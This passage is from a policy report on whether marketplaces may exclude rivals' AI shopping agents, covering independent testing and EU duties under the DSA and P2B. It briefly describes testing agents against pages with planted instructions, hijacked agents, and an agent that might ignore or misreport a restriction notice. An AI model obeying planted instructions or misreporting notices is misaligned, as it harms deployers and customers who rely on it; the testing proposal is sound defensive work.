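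Independent testing would help show whether an operator excludes a rival's agent for security or for profit. Testers could send the operator's agent and the rival's agent to the same 1,000 pages with planted instructions. If the operator's agent obeyed the instructions on 30 pages and the rival's on 32, the test would give no security reason to exclude only the rival. If the rival's agent obeyed them on 300, an exclusion would be easier to defend, even if the operator profited from it.

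The operator should also use the narrowest measure that solves the stated problem. It could limit agents' requests, ask the customer to confirm each purchase, or require agents to identify themselves. If a rival meets these conditions and remains banned, security is a less convincing explanation for the ban.

Safety standards can also exclude competitors. Bouzoukas warns that minimum standards can protect established companies if compliance depends on a proprietary certification badge. He considers the risk avoidable because smaller marketplaces can perform the basic duties and independent reviewers can check compliance without privileged access. Similarly, an operator could publish its admission tests and let an outside body run them on the operator's own agent as well.

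European competition rules only partly address AI agents. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's main law on competition in digital markets, regulates certain "core platform services". Göhsl (2026) explains in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that AI agents do not currently qualify. The relevant definition requires a platform to have contracts with both the consumer and the business, but a shopping agent can buy from a retailer without its own contract with that retailer. This gap concerns the duties of companies that provide agents and does not settle whether a large marketplace may exclude a rival's agent.

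### Duties under EU law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) already requires parts of a fair procedure. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If a service restricts a post, a payment or an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must describe the relevant facts, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

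Article 20 adds a right to complain about decisions by online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' information available to the public. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and platforms may not decide them by automated means alone. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20, but not from Article 17.

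Article 15 of the Act requires all but small providers to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Researchers could use the database to look for patterns in how platforms treat agents, if the statements identify which accounts are agents.

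These articles may not cover every restriction of an agent. The duties to give reasons and hear complaints apply only when the decision is about information that the user provided. A misleading listing is clearly such information. It is less clear whether the duties apply when an agent overloads a service, fails to deliver an order or shops without permission, because the platform operator is then objecting to the agent's conduct rather than to information.

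The 2019 platform-to-business (P2B) regulation fills part of this gap for businesses that sell to consumers through a platform. Under Article 4, the platform must give reasons when it restricts or suspends a business, whether or not the dispute concerns information. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the whole service. Article 11 requires a free internal complaints system, again with an exemption for small platforms. These protections could help the deployer of an agent that sells translations to consumers, but not someone whose agent only buys or a seller whose only customers are businesses.

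The future of the P2B Regulation is uncertain. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. According to Göhsl, the Commission considers much of the regulation redundant because of the DSA. The Council, which represents the member states, disagreed in part. A compromise text from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), does not include Articles 4 and 11 in its list of articles to delete. The text also gives both articles an expiry date of 31 December 2032, but this appears to be left over from the Commission's plan for a full repeal.

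The negotiating position that the Council adopted on 21 October 2026 would repeal only parts of P2B, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. According to a June note from the Council of the EU, national leaders had wanted agreement on the package by the end of 2026. P2B remains in force until the institutions adopt a final text.

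### Who receives the reasons when an agent holds the account?

The DSA protects the "recipient of the service", defined as a natural or legal person who uses the service. An agent is neither, so the operator owes its DSA duties to the person or company behind the account, usually the deployer. P2B likewise protects the business that sells through the platform, whatever software it uses.

It is less obvious who has a right to reasons when a company provides an agent that customers use in their own accounts, as Meta does with Muse. Suppose a marketplace in the EU blocks the agent but leaves the customers' accounts open. The customers are recipients of the marketplace's service, and the block limits how they can use it. But they might have no right to reasons, because the marketplace blocked the tool rather than objecting to information they had provided. The company that provides the agent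 may have the most to lose, but it may not count as a recipient if it acts only through its customers' accounts.

Article 17 requires a platform to give a statement of reasons only if it knows the recipient's electronic contact details, so a deployer who registers an agent without a working address may receive no explanation. A spammer may not be entitled to one either, because Article 17 excludes deceptive high-volume commercial content.

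The deployer's role also affects how long a suspension lasts. Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable time. The platform must consider the user's intention if it can identify what that was. If an outsider hijacked the agent, the platform must therefore consider what the deployer intended rather than what the planted instructions told the agent to do.

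The operator should send its reasons for a restriction to an address that the deployer reads, even if it also notifies the agent. An agent might ignore or misreport the notice, and the deployer could then miss the appeal deadline.
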